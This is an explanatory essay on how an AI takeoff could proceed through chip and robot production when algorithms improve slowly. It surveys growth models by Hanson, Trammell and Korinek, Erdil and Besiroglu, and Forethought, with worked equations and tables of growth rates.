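# AI takeoff driven by chips and robots when algorithms improve slowly

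## How chips and robots can feed back into growth

An AI takeoff is a period in which advances in artificial intelligence transform the economy far faster than earlier technologies did. In the best-known accounts, AI systems become good at AI research, find better algorithms, and improve themselves on roughly the chips that already exist. Another group of models depends much less on better software. These models start from the point where machines can do human work. Because factories can build more of these machines, the economy can use this year's output to expand next year's workforce.

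*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers research nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also divides expectations by whether algorithms or chips and robots drive takeoff. People who expect a fast takeoff think better algorithms will produce an explosion of AI capability within 3 to 12 months. People who expect a slower one think algorithms will contribute very little, and that chips and robots will drive takeoff over 5 to 20 years. According to 80,000 Hours, the slower camp is mostly economists, which is unsurprising because its argument is ordinary growth theory with one assumption changed.

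### Why the number of workers limits growth today

Countries save part of what they produce and turn it into machines, buildings and roads, but they can't turn it into people. If a factory doubles in size and keeps the same staff, it will make more, but far less than twice as much.

Economists express this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the growth literature on advanced AI, use the standard form:

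Y = F(AK, BL)

Here Y is yearly output, K is capital (machines, buildings and so on), L is labour, and A and B are how productive technology makes each unit of capital and labour. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

The gain from doubling capital alone depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5 and capital (K) and labour (L) carry equal weight, output is Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L). With one unit of each, output is 1. Doubling capital raises output by a third. As capital grows without limit, output approaches 2 but never passes it, because every job that needs a person still has the same number of people. Any elasticity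 below 1 creates a similar ceiling. An elasticity of 0.5 isn't an extreme choice, since Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists values from 0.5 to 0.67 for the related elasticity between tasks in published models of AI-driven growth.

Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at one or lower. So labour, the scarcer input, limits output, and rich countries have kept growing mainly by making each worker more productive, at about 2% a year.

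Now suppose a machine can do any job a person can. In the extreme case capital and labour become perfect substitutes and the formula turns into a sum:

Y = AK + BL

Human labour still adds BL to output, but its supply no longer limits growth. A is now the number of new machines one machine can build in a year. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to a rise in population through immigration. The difference that matters for growth is that an economy can manufacture as many robots as its savings will pay for.

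### From output to chips to workers, and back

Chips can feed back into growth if the money they earn leads companies to buy more of them. 80,000 Hours uses a round figure of $2 an hour for running an AI chip. If that chip did the work of a human professional, it could bring in $20 an hour, perhaps $200, and that margin would attract investment in chips until something else ran short. Anthropic, an AI developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November 2026 entry in *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. This increase is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks, because revenue did not pay for all the chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that AI companies still finance their spending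 largely from outside investment, so the loop currently depends partly on investors' expectations.

The next step turns chips into workers:

AI workers = compute × algorithmic efficiency ÷ compute needed per worker

Effective compute is the available computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which starts at 1 and rises as software gets more out of the same chips. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this using one estimate that the human brain does about 10^15 operations a second. If AI software were as capable and as efficient as a brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. No such software existed, so the figure describes only the capacity of the hardware. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise the number to 20 million. If efficiency never rose above 1, the number would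 still double each time the stock of chips doubled. On Trammell and Korinek's figures, that has happened about every ten months for six years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more recent estimate of seven months.

Those workers raise output, and the extra output is used to buy more chips. AI labour can also improve algorithms and chip designs and build more chip factories. These three development loops run at different speeds.

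On its own, though, the chip loop would eventually stall. AI workers without bodies can write, plan and design, but at some point the economy has as much of that work as it can use. 80,000 Hours imagines a world in which everyone already has a hundred PhDs checking every small decision. One more chip would then earn less than it costs to make, so nobody would make it. Physical shortages also limit the loop. AI data centres use about 1% of the world's electricity, and after a few more years of yearly doubling they would need more new power stations than today's construction industry could build.

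Robots solve both problems. They do the physical jobs that the surplus of thinking can't do, including building power plants, chip factories and more robots. Once the robots work, this second loop needs no further improvement in software. Its speed depends on how long it takes to build the whole chain, from solar panels and chip factories to robots.

### Fast growth and accelerating growth

If a machine worker costs $100,000, including its share of the factory that made it, and yields $50,000 a year after power, repairs and wear, its owners can expand their stock of machine workers by 50% a year by spending the whole yield on more of them. If they reinvest the money as it comes in (continuous compounding), a stock growing at rate g doubles in 0.693 ÷ g years, which is about 1.4 years here. If the owners consume half the yield, the stock grows by 25% a year and doubles in about 2.8 years.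 An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

If each machine adds half a machine a year, the stock doubles every 1.4 years. That is very fast, but the growth rate stays at 50% however many machines there are. Owners can raise the rate by reinvesting more of the output, but only until they reinvest all of it. For the growth rate to keep rising, each machine has to become more productive over time. This can happen if technology improves, so that the same machine yields more or costs less, or if there are increasing returns, so that doubling the number of machines more than doubles their total output.

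| Starting from one unit of machines | Growth rate at start | Stock after 5 years | Stock after 10 years | Growth rate after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the yield reinvested | 25% | 3.5 | 12 | 25% |
| All reinvested | 50% | 12 | 148 | 50% |
| All reinvested, yield per machine improving 10% a year | 50% | 26 | about 5,400 | 136% |
| All reinvested, doubling the machines raises output 2.14 times | 50% | 18 | 1,024 | 100% |

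In the increasing-returns case, the formula makes the stock infinite after 20 years, so some limit outside the formula must take over before then.

Cunningham and colleagues state the general rule in terms of technology, but it also applies to machines. The rule uses an elasticity, which is the percentage by which a variable's yearly increase rises when its level rises by 1%. Growth slows toward zero if the elasticity is below one, continues at a constant rate if it is exactly one, and accelerates if it is above one. When machines build machines with fixed technology, the elasticity is exactly one, so a small change in the elasticity in either direction changes the long-run path.

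Doubling an AI company's compute lets it run twice as many AI workers and also train better ones, so its revenue might more than double. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading companies have been growing their compute by a factor of 3 to 4 each year and their revenue by a factor of 4 to 5. This is limited evidence about the long run, because AI is still a small part of the economy, with many uses left to fill, and competition could push prices down. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better AI capabilities raise output, higher output leads to more training compute, and more compute improves capabilities. This loop can accelerate progress without better algorithms if output responds strongly enough to capabilities, but they found little direct evidence on how strongly it does respond.

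Inputs that nobody can manufacture, such as land and minerals, push growth down. Trammell and Korinek show that if such a fixed input has a constant share of income and technology doesn't change, machine-driven growth eventually levels off. They don't expect this to matter soon. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and humanity uses less than a five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers. If the share were 5%, steady technological progress would still make the economy grow 20 times as fast as technology improves in the long run. But the example's constant growth of 50% a year assumes that land and materials stay cheap.

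### Where better technology comes from

Growth theory treats new technology as the product of research, and the standard equation, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, is

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, at most 1 in the usual version, allows for duplicated work, which means that twice as many researchers working in parallel make less than twice the progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so the same research effort produces a smaller percentage gain as A rises. Economists call models built on this equation semi-endogenous because progress comes from research inside the model but can't continue at a steady rate unless research effort keeps growing.

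In the equation, technology (A) improves at a constant rate when λ times the growth rate of research effort (R) equals β times the growth rate of A. Trammell and Korinek take λ/β to be about 1/3 for the economy as a whole, based on work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing at 1%.

That ratio of 1/3 suggests that automating research alone is unlikely to set off explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if machines take over research while production still needs people, long-run technology growth rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, after a temporary burst. If machines also take over production, the economy can accelerate even where returns to research are poor. For example, if a machine workforce grows at 50% a year and a fixed share of it does research, the same ratio implies that technology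 improves by about 17% a year, which then raises the workforce's growth rate above 50%.

This holds only if extra researchers keep being useful. But Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that with millions of virtual researchers, the hard part may be dividing the work and combining the results, which could cap the pace of progress no matter how many more are added.

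### Two meanings of slow algorithmic progress

People who say that a takeoff could happen with slow algorithmic progress may have either of two situations in mind.

In one scenario, algorithms keep improving as they have until full automation, the point at which AI and robots can do every task that production needs at a competitive cost. Algorithms then stop improving, so the compute needed per AI worker stays fixed, and growth comes from building more chips and robots. Chip designs, robots and factories may still improve. In this scenario, slow algorithmic progress affects how fast the economy grows after automation.

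In the other case, algorithms improve slowly throughout. Software that could replace a worker then needs far more compute than it would with faster progress, so automation has to wait until the economy has built enough chips. Slow algorithmic progress therefore delays the start of the feedback loops as well as slowing them down.

The speed of algorithmic progress is usually measured by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. A gain of 3× means that a third of the compute will do a year later. Many estimates are close to 3×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, lists three: an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, or 2.8× a year; about 3×, based on the falling prices of open models; and a 2025 guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Tadepalli combines four estimates into one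 of about 2.5×, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6×.

Some recent estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, estimates about 6× a year, or 9× for the models with the best algorithms. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The highest figure, about 60×, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6× when data and model size are held fixed.

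So present progress is probably somewhere between 2.5× and 10× a year, and 1.5× would count as slow. (By the standards of any other industry, getting 50% more out of the same equipment every year would be astonishing.)

If algorithms improve slowly, a takeoff depends heavily on whether AI that can do only part of the work earns enough to keep chip spending rising. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the recent growth of effective compute into 1.5× a year from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from rising investment and 3× from algorithms. If full automation needed 1,000 times today's effective compute, a figure chosen purely for illustration, it would take 2.9 years with all three factors running, 3.9 years if the algorithmic gain fell to 1.6× a year, and 5.2 years with no algorithmic gain. If investment also stopped growing, leaving only cheaper hardware, it would take 17 years.

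Automation might also happen without AI getting cheaper. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines able to do all work are possible at any price, ordinary wage growth will eventually make them worth buying. Wages growing at 2% a year take 35 years to double, so this is a reason to expect automation at some point, but it doesn't help much in predicting when.

Under both meanings, algorithms and compute are harder to separate than the formulas suggest, because some algorithms help only at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern language models with the older LSTM design by retraining them at small scale. With little compute, all the innovations it tested gave a combined gain of about 8×, while an earlier estimate for a decade of progress was 22,000×. Projecting the results up to 2023 levels of compute closes most of the gap. At those levels, the switch from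 LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho points out that this projection spans five orders of magnitude, and he thinks better training data also explains much of the measured progress. If the finding holds even roughly, an economy that stopped inventing algorithms but kept building chips would still see some efficiency gains as old ideas reached the scale at which they work best. A shortage of chips would also slow algorithmic progress.

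## Growth when machine workers are a form of capital

In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson added machine workers to a standard growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* and got growth of 45% a year. His main model has no separate term for better algorithms, and nearly all of the growth depends on changes in the price of computer hardware.

### An early model with falling computer prices

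In Hanson's model, every job makes the others more valuable. While computers do only a few jobs, better computers make people in the remaining jobs more productive, and wages rise. Within a single job, though, a computer replaces the person once it is cheaper. As computers get cheaper, they spread job by job, starting where people have the smallest advantage, so machine intelligence doesn't arrive on a particular date.

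The switch from people to machines can still be quick. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows at 22% a year, the share of jobs done by machines rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years.

Falling prices also give investors a reason to wait. A computer whose price halves every two years loses value at about 35% a year, and it has to earn back that loss as well as the interest. At 5% interest, a $100,000 machine must bring in $40,000 a year. Once machines do compete with people for every job, wages fall as fast as computer prices. (People can still get richer if they own a steady share of the capital.)

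Output in the model depends on labour with an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers with 0.02 and all other capital with 0.5. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Hanson assumed diminishing returns deliberately, to rule out accelerating growth and keep his estimates conservative. The growth rate is then

growth = (a + l × n + c × p) ÷ (1 − k − c)

Here a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), n is population growth (1.5%) and p is the rate at which computer prices fall (35%). The exponents on human labour, computers and other capital are l, c and k. Before machine intelligence, the economy grows 4.3% a year. When machines can do any job, labour's exponent shifts to computers, so l falls to 0 and c rises to 0.27. Growth then rises to 45%, and the doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months.

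Putting slower price falls into the same formula shows how much work the hardware is doing:

| Computer prices halve every | Growth before machine intelligence | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 45% |
| 2.5 years | 4.0% | 37% |
| 5 years | 3.4% | 21% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 12% |
| never | 2.9% | 4.3% |

If hardware never gets cheaper, an unlimited supply of machine workers adds less than one and a half percentage points to growth. Reinvestment has diminishing returns, so only better technology sustains growth. This result depends on the exponents adding up to 0.77. If they added up to 0.95, the same formula would give growth of 20% a year, even with flat hardware prices.

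Hanson also tried a version of his model in which technology improves and computers get cheaper as producers gain experience. In that version, reducing labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. He left this version out of his main estimates to stay conservative.

The price assumption dates from the 1990s. Hanson announced the first version of the paper, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), on a mailing list. In the 2001 text he noted that hardware trends would make brain-sized computers cheap around 2025. He also cited his own projection from historical growth rates, which gave about the same median date for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. No such shift has happened. Trammell and Korinek report that economic data up to 2025 show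 no rise in the growth rate.

### Growth at a fixed cost per AI worker

The next calculation lets nothing get cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assume that technology and hardware prices both stand still, and that doubling all inputs doubles output:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L counts workers, human or AI, and K is all other capital. A is a constant set using the US economy of 2019, when 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output.

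They then estimate the cost of an AI worker. They assume that the human brain does 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year, and that hardware delivers about 2 × 10^18 operations per dollar. Matching a brain's computation for a year would therefore cost about $15,000, assuming that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as a brain does.

If the economy saves a share s of its output, growth is fastest when 70% of that saving buys AI workers and 30% buys other capital. The long-run growth rate is then

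growth = 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7

where c is the cost of an AI worker in dollars. With s at 20%, an ordinary saving rate for a Western country, and c at $15,000, growth is 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use that rate as their threshold for explosive growth.

On these numbers, each AI worker gets about $6,400 of equipment and produces about $32,000 a year. That is much less than the $111,000 an American worker produced, but the AI worker and its equipment together cost only $21,400. Each dollar of capital therefore produces about $1.50 a year, and saving a fifth of that gives growth of about 30% a year.

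The American worker had $389,000 of capital, 60 times as much. So the calculation assumes that an economy can replace most of its buildings and machinery with more workers. If each AI worker needed as much equipment as an American worker has now, growth would be about 5.5%, and it would rise only to 5.7% if the AI workers themselves cost nothing.

Growth is proportional to the saving rate. It is less sensitive to the cost of a worker, but the uncertainty about that cost is far greater:

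| Cost per AI worker | Example | Growth, saving 20% | Growth, saving 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | hardware ten times cheaper | 151% | 302% |
| $15,000 | central case | 30% | 60% |
| $45,000 | software needs three times the brain's computing power | 14% | 28% |
| $115,000 | central case plus a $100,000 robot | 7% | 14% |
| $150,000 | brain does 10^16 operations a second | 6% | 12% |

The last row uses a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. Under that estimate, even an economy that saved everything would only just reach 30% growth. If algorithmic progress stalls when software is a tenth as efficient as the brain, an AI worker costs $150,000, and growth is 6% until hardware gets cheaper.

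Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about 2.5 years for hardware prices, close to what Hanson assumed. At that pace, a tenfold drop takes a little over eight years. Long-run growth in Hanson's model depends on how fast prices are falling, so it slows when they stop falling. In the model with constant returns, it depends on how low prices have fallen, so growth stays fast after they level off.

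### Costs missing from the estimate

The $15,000 doesn't include a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of about $100,000 for industrial robots that do work such as spot welding, but they don't add it because they expect prices to fall as production grows. Growth would be 7% if every AI worker needed a robot at that price, and 11% if half of them did. So robot prices matter more than chip prices for the physical economy, at least at the prices they quote.

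The growth equations also leave out wear. They treat the $15,000 as a one-off payment for a worker that lasts, but it is the cost of one year of brain-sized computing, with a $30,000 chip and a $30,000 energy bill spread over three years of use. According to a footnote in the paper, if 30% of all capital wore out each year, the saving rate would have to double to 40% to keep growth at 30%. At a saving rate of 20%, that much wear would cancel the growth, whereas growth would be about 10% if chips wore out at 30% a year and other capital at 5%.

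Accounting for other omissions would raise the estimate. A chip can run for 8,760 hours a year, over four times what a full-time employee works, but the calculation counts it as one worker. Developers can also copy their best system as often as they like, and software could become more efficient than the brain. However, a rush to buy AI workers would lower the estimate by driving up the price of chips, which the calculation holds fixed.

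Turning savings into working capital takes time, and Erdil and Besiroglu check the effect of this delay separately. If investment responds with an average lag of one year, growth falls from 30% to 24%, and with a lag of a little over three years it falls to 18.5%. They fairly regard this reduction as small compared with the other uncertainties, but it puts growth well below their own threshold.

They don't strongly endorse the calculation. It is best read as showing that growth can be fast without new technology if machine workers are cheap enough, and that 2023 prices were somewhere near that threshold.

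### AI workers who also do research

In this calculation, growth stays at 30% however large the AI workforce becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth accelerates if the workforce produces ideas as well as goods.

It uses Jones's research equation, with λ/β, the return on research effort, at 0.32, a figure for the US economy from Bloom and colleagues. Growth accelerates if

d + λ/β > 1

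where d is the returns to scale on everything that money can add: machines, buildings and AI workers. If d is 1, doubling them all doubles output. With λ/β at 0.32, d only has to exceed 0.68, so acceleration needs a doubling of these inputs to raise output by a little over 60%.

If d is 1 and researchers never duplicate each other's work, the long-run growth rate rises with output to the power 0.24, so each tenfold increase in output raises the growth rate by about 75%. An economy on this path growing at 30% would grow at about 52% once it was ten times larger, and at 92% once it was a hundred times larger. This doesn't depend on better algorithms, because the technology that improves can be mines, motors or chip factories.

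The evidence for this argument is historical. Before industrialisation, richer societies could feed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth slowly accelerated. When birth rates fell, greater wealth no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI workers would restore the link, because an economy could use its output to build more of them. They call the evidence moderately strong, but give some weight to explanations of growth based on institutions, which would make a larger workforce matter less.

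### How replaceable labour has to be

Both models assume that an AI worker is a perfect substitute for a person. Trammell and Korinek's survey shows that growth without new technology requires only that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour stay above 1. An earlier, longer version of the survey sets out the cases, which the following example illustrates with numbers. Labour stays fixed at one unit, capital and labour start with equal weight, and output starts at 1.

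| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 units of capital | Output with 10,000 units | Growth from adding capital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | stops |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | continues, but slows toward zero |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | can continue at a constant rate |
| Perfect substitutes | 50 | 5,000 | can continue at a constant rate |

With an elasticity of 2, each unit of capital still produces a quarter of a unit of output however much capital there is. The economy grows at the saving rate times that yield, minus depreciation. At a saving rate of 20%, growth is 5% a year before depreciation. An elasticity above 1 guarantees that growth can continue if the yield is high enough to cover depreciation, but growth may still be slow.

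Explosive growth may not require machines to replace labour everywhere. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build machines without people, while consumer goods still need human workers. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour in consumer goods is 1, and capital has a one-third weight there, a machine stock growing at 30% a year raises consumption by 10% a year. If the elasticity is below 1, consumption levels off even as the machine stock keeps growing. The stock of factories, power plants and robots could therefore grow explosively without similar growth in services such as haircuts and childcare.

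The survey also explains why machines add so little growth in Hanson's model unless hardware gets cheaper. His exponents leave 0.23 for inputs that nobody can accumulate, such as land, while Erdil and Besiroglu's leave nothing. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5% of income, which is much closer to Erdil and Besiroglu's zero.

### The knife-edge objection

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a think-tank essay written in reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, objects that the result may be a mathematical artifact because it requires the exponent on capital to be exactly 1. Growth eventually fades if the exponent is even slightly below 1, and output becomes infinite in finite time if it is slightly above. Since diminishing returns are nearly universal in economics, the essay predicts that AI will bring a temporary speed-up, possibly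 a dramatic one, but not sustained growth of 30% a year.

The mathematics is right, but "eventually" can be a very long time. Take an economy that saves a constant share of output and never improves its technology, and whose machine stock is growing at 30% a year at the start. If the exponent on machines is x, growth after t years is

growth = 30% ÷ (1 + (1 − x) × 0.3 × t)

| Exponent | Extra output from doubling the machines | Growth after 20 years | Growth after 50 years | Years until growth halves | Machine stock by then |
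|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 30% | never | – |
| 0.95 | 93% | 23% | 17% | 67 | 1 million times larger |
| 0.9 | 87% | 19% | 12% | 33 | 1,000 times larger |
| 0.8 | 74% | 14% | 7.5% | 17 | 32 times larger |
| 0.7 | 62% | 11% | 5.5% | 11 | 10 times larger |

Over a few decades, an economy with an exponent of 0.95 grows much like one with constant returns (an exponent of 1), until it has vastly more machines. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year and growth still starts at 30%, the growth rate halves in about two thirds of the time shown. With an exponent of 0.9, this takes 22 years, by which time the economy has over 100 times as many machines as at the start.

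At the high end of the table, physical limits would probably matter first. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could expand its built-up land roughly 100-fold and its energy use 1,000-fold. With an exponent of 0.9 or more, an economy that needed land in proportion to its machines would run out of land before its growth rate had halved.

Growth also doesn't fade to zero if technology keeps improving. Under Trammell and Korinek's fixed-resource formula, it settles at the rate of technological progress divided by (1 − x), where x is the exponent. If technology improves at 1% a year, growth settles at 20% a year for an exponent of 0.95, 10% for 0.9 and 5% for 0.8. The same formula gives Hanson's 4.3% growth with flat hardware prices when the exponent is 0.77.

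So the objection is stronger the more steeply returns diminish, but the essay doesn't estimate how steeply they do. Today's resource share of below 5% suggests an exponent of about 0.95, but that share could rise as machines become plentiful and land doesn't. The exponent would then fall, and growth would fade sooner than the table shows.

Research lowers the returns to scale needed for growth to accelerate rather than fade. With λ/β at 0.32, the dividing line is 0.68 instead of 1, and current estimates of returns to scale are well above that. The 0.32 comes from a study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in the US halves every 13 years, so it already includes that decline. The Foundation for American Innovation essay cites the same finding to argue that 0.32 is unlikely to hold, and predicts that the return on research will trend toward zero without a major breakthrough.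 If λ/β fell to 0.1, the dividing line would rise to 0.9, but the 30% calculation wouldn't change because it involves no research.

The essay's other main argument is that demand would limit growth. If owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, it argues, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. It also argues that people can only enjoy so much, and that goods nobody wants add nothing to GDP. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, owners save only a fifth of output, so consumption also grows at 30% a year. It is harder to say whether people would keep wanting twice as much every two and a third years.

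Erdil and Besiroglu accept that growth is harder when it must come from higher consumption per person instead of more people, especially if AI can't speed up the invention of new products. But they argue that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude without new technology. They also argue that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if weak consumer demand held GDP down.

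## Feedback from chip design and chip production

Hanson assumes that computer prices fall by 35% a year, while Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% calculation holds them constant. Neither calculation includes the effect of AI workers making chips cheaper, although AI could take over chip design and chip factory construction like any other jobs. Once it does, the cost of an AI worker depends partly on how many AI workers there already are.

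*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), an essay from the research nonprofit Forethought, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using computing power. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon, and the same factories then make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them to produce more chips.

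### Three loops with different delays

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a leading AI model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | many months to bring new technology into factories and print new chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 times, or 10^14 with all the sun's energy |

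Forethought calls these chances and limits very rough. The last column gives the factor by which each loop could multiply effective compute.

AI would probably take over the work in the order the table lists it. Software research would come first because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own employees doing it. Chip research, as Forethought defines it, also happens largely on computers, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing an idea requires a physical experiment. Chip production would come last because it involves a huge variety of physical jobs, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

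The delays vary a lot within each loop. Nvidia's new designs can often go straight into production, whereas ASML has to build its improved machines and chipmakers have to install them. Critics pointed out that ASML's improvements often need new factories as well. The authors agreed, which lengthens the delay in part of the chip technology loop from months to years.

A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. For software, Forethought uses an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that doubling the thinking that goes into research yields 1.2 doublings of output. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, so the loop could fade quickly or accelerate sharply. The figure for chip research appears much higher, at about 5 doublings. For chip production, where machines build machines, the figure is exactly one with fixed technology. Any improvement in robot technology raises it above one,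 unless scarce materials offset the gain. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, a related essay, the robot growth rate doubles if robots become twice as easy to make.

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by the feedback loops they need. A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop, an AI-technology explosion also needs the chip technology loop, and a full-stack explosion needs those two plus the chip production loop. Forethought estimates their chances of accelerating at 50%, 75% and 90% respectively, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

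### What remains when the software loop is weak

In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, software and chip technology can't sustain acceleration even together, but adding chip production still produces a full-stack explosion. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because factories take years to build, then speeds up until effective compute doubles every few months or faster.

Software keeps improving in this scenario, but not fast enough to accelerate on its own. If algorithms didn't improve at all, the takeoff would be slower at the start. By the figures in *From AGI to ASI*, cheaper hardware and rising investment together multiply compute by about 3.75 a year, compared with 11 when algorithms improve too.

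If algorithms stopped improving, there would also be less total room for progress, though much would remain. Forethought thinks a full-stack explosion could gain 23 factors of ten with energy captured on Earth, 12 from software and 11 from hardware. At 3.75× a year, using up the hardware gains would take 19 years. If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have so far, Forethought's figures imply that hardware would bring about four more jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and software another four.

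In an intermediate "bumpy" scenario, software takes off quickly but stalls after a gain of about 1,000×, and further progress then depends on chips.

Forethought expects AI to take over the quickest steps first, and the resulting progress to help shorten the slow ones, for example through faster ways to build factories. The longest delays therefore wouldn't set the pace. This argument is reasonable when software is improving rapidly, but when it isn't, much of that early progress doesn't happen, so the first few years depend more on how long factories take to build today.

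A full-stack explosion could look more like AI labour making the whole economy bigger than like a campaign to automate chip factories, because more chips need more power stations, mines and construction equipment. Critics suggested this, and the authors accepted it. In that form, the explosion is very close to the growth models with machine workers, with chip research added.

A software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI chips are. If progress instead depends on building things, Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to play a larger role, since they have industrial capacity, permissive rules, or both.

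### Returns to chip research

The figure of 5 doublings comes from the history of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) compared this growth with the research behind it. The paper added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

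From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors per chip grew at a steady 35% a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of 6.8% a year.

This is a famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but it favors the chip technology loop because transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times. In Jones's research equation, that puts the return on research, λ/β, at 35 ÷ 6.8, or about 5, compared with about 0.3 for the economy as a whole.

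Bloom and colleagues found that semiconductors had the mildest diminishing returns of all the cases they measured where returns clearly diminished. They set λ to 1, which gives a β of 0.2 for semiconductors, 3.4 for the whole economy and as much as 7.2 for corn yields. Research productivity in semiconductors still fell quickly, because demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept adding researchers.

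The estimate of 5 changes with the choice of research to count:

| Research counted | Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 | Doublings of transistor count per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, based on each firm's share of semiconductor patents | 8× | 7.3 |
| Main estimate | 18× | 5.1 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26× | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347× | 2.6 |

Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its row partly reflects its growth from a small company into a large one. The row is useful as a pessimistic case, and even there doubling research more than doubles the result. Allowing for duplicated work doesn't change the ratio, because λ and β would both have to be lower to fit the same history, but it would weaken the response to a sudden, large increase in researchers. If λ were 0.75, ten times as many researchers would make progress 5.6 times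 as fast.

A larger problem is that Moore's law describes transistor counts, while an AI company cares about computing power per dollar. If research had grown at the same rate but hardware prices had halved every two and a half years, the pace that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, the return would be about 4. The blog Nintil notes that Bloom and colleagues take the optimistic view that progress on such measures continues as usual. They point out that a slowdown would strengthen their finding that ideas are getting harder to find. It would also weaken the feedback loop, since less progress from the same research means a lower return.

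### Why the simple calculation is too fast

Suppose AI takes over chip research while its software stands still and companies spend a constant amount on chips. The number of AI researchers then rises in line with chip performance per dollar, P. If P starts at 1 and initially grows at 35% a year, the research equation becomes

growth rate of P = 35% × P^f ÷ P^0.2

AI does a share f of chip research. All other research inputs, including human researchers, laboratories and test production, stay at their starting levels. P^0.2 represents ideas getting harder to find.

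If AI does everything, f is 1 and each doubling of P raises the growth rate by 74%. The first doubling takes 18 months and the second takes 10. P becomes infinite after 3.6 years in this naive calculation, which gives growth that is far too fast.

| Share of chip research that AI does | Years to 2× | Years to 10× | Years to 200× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 100%, with a one-year delay | 2.0 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
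| 50% | 1.8 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
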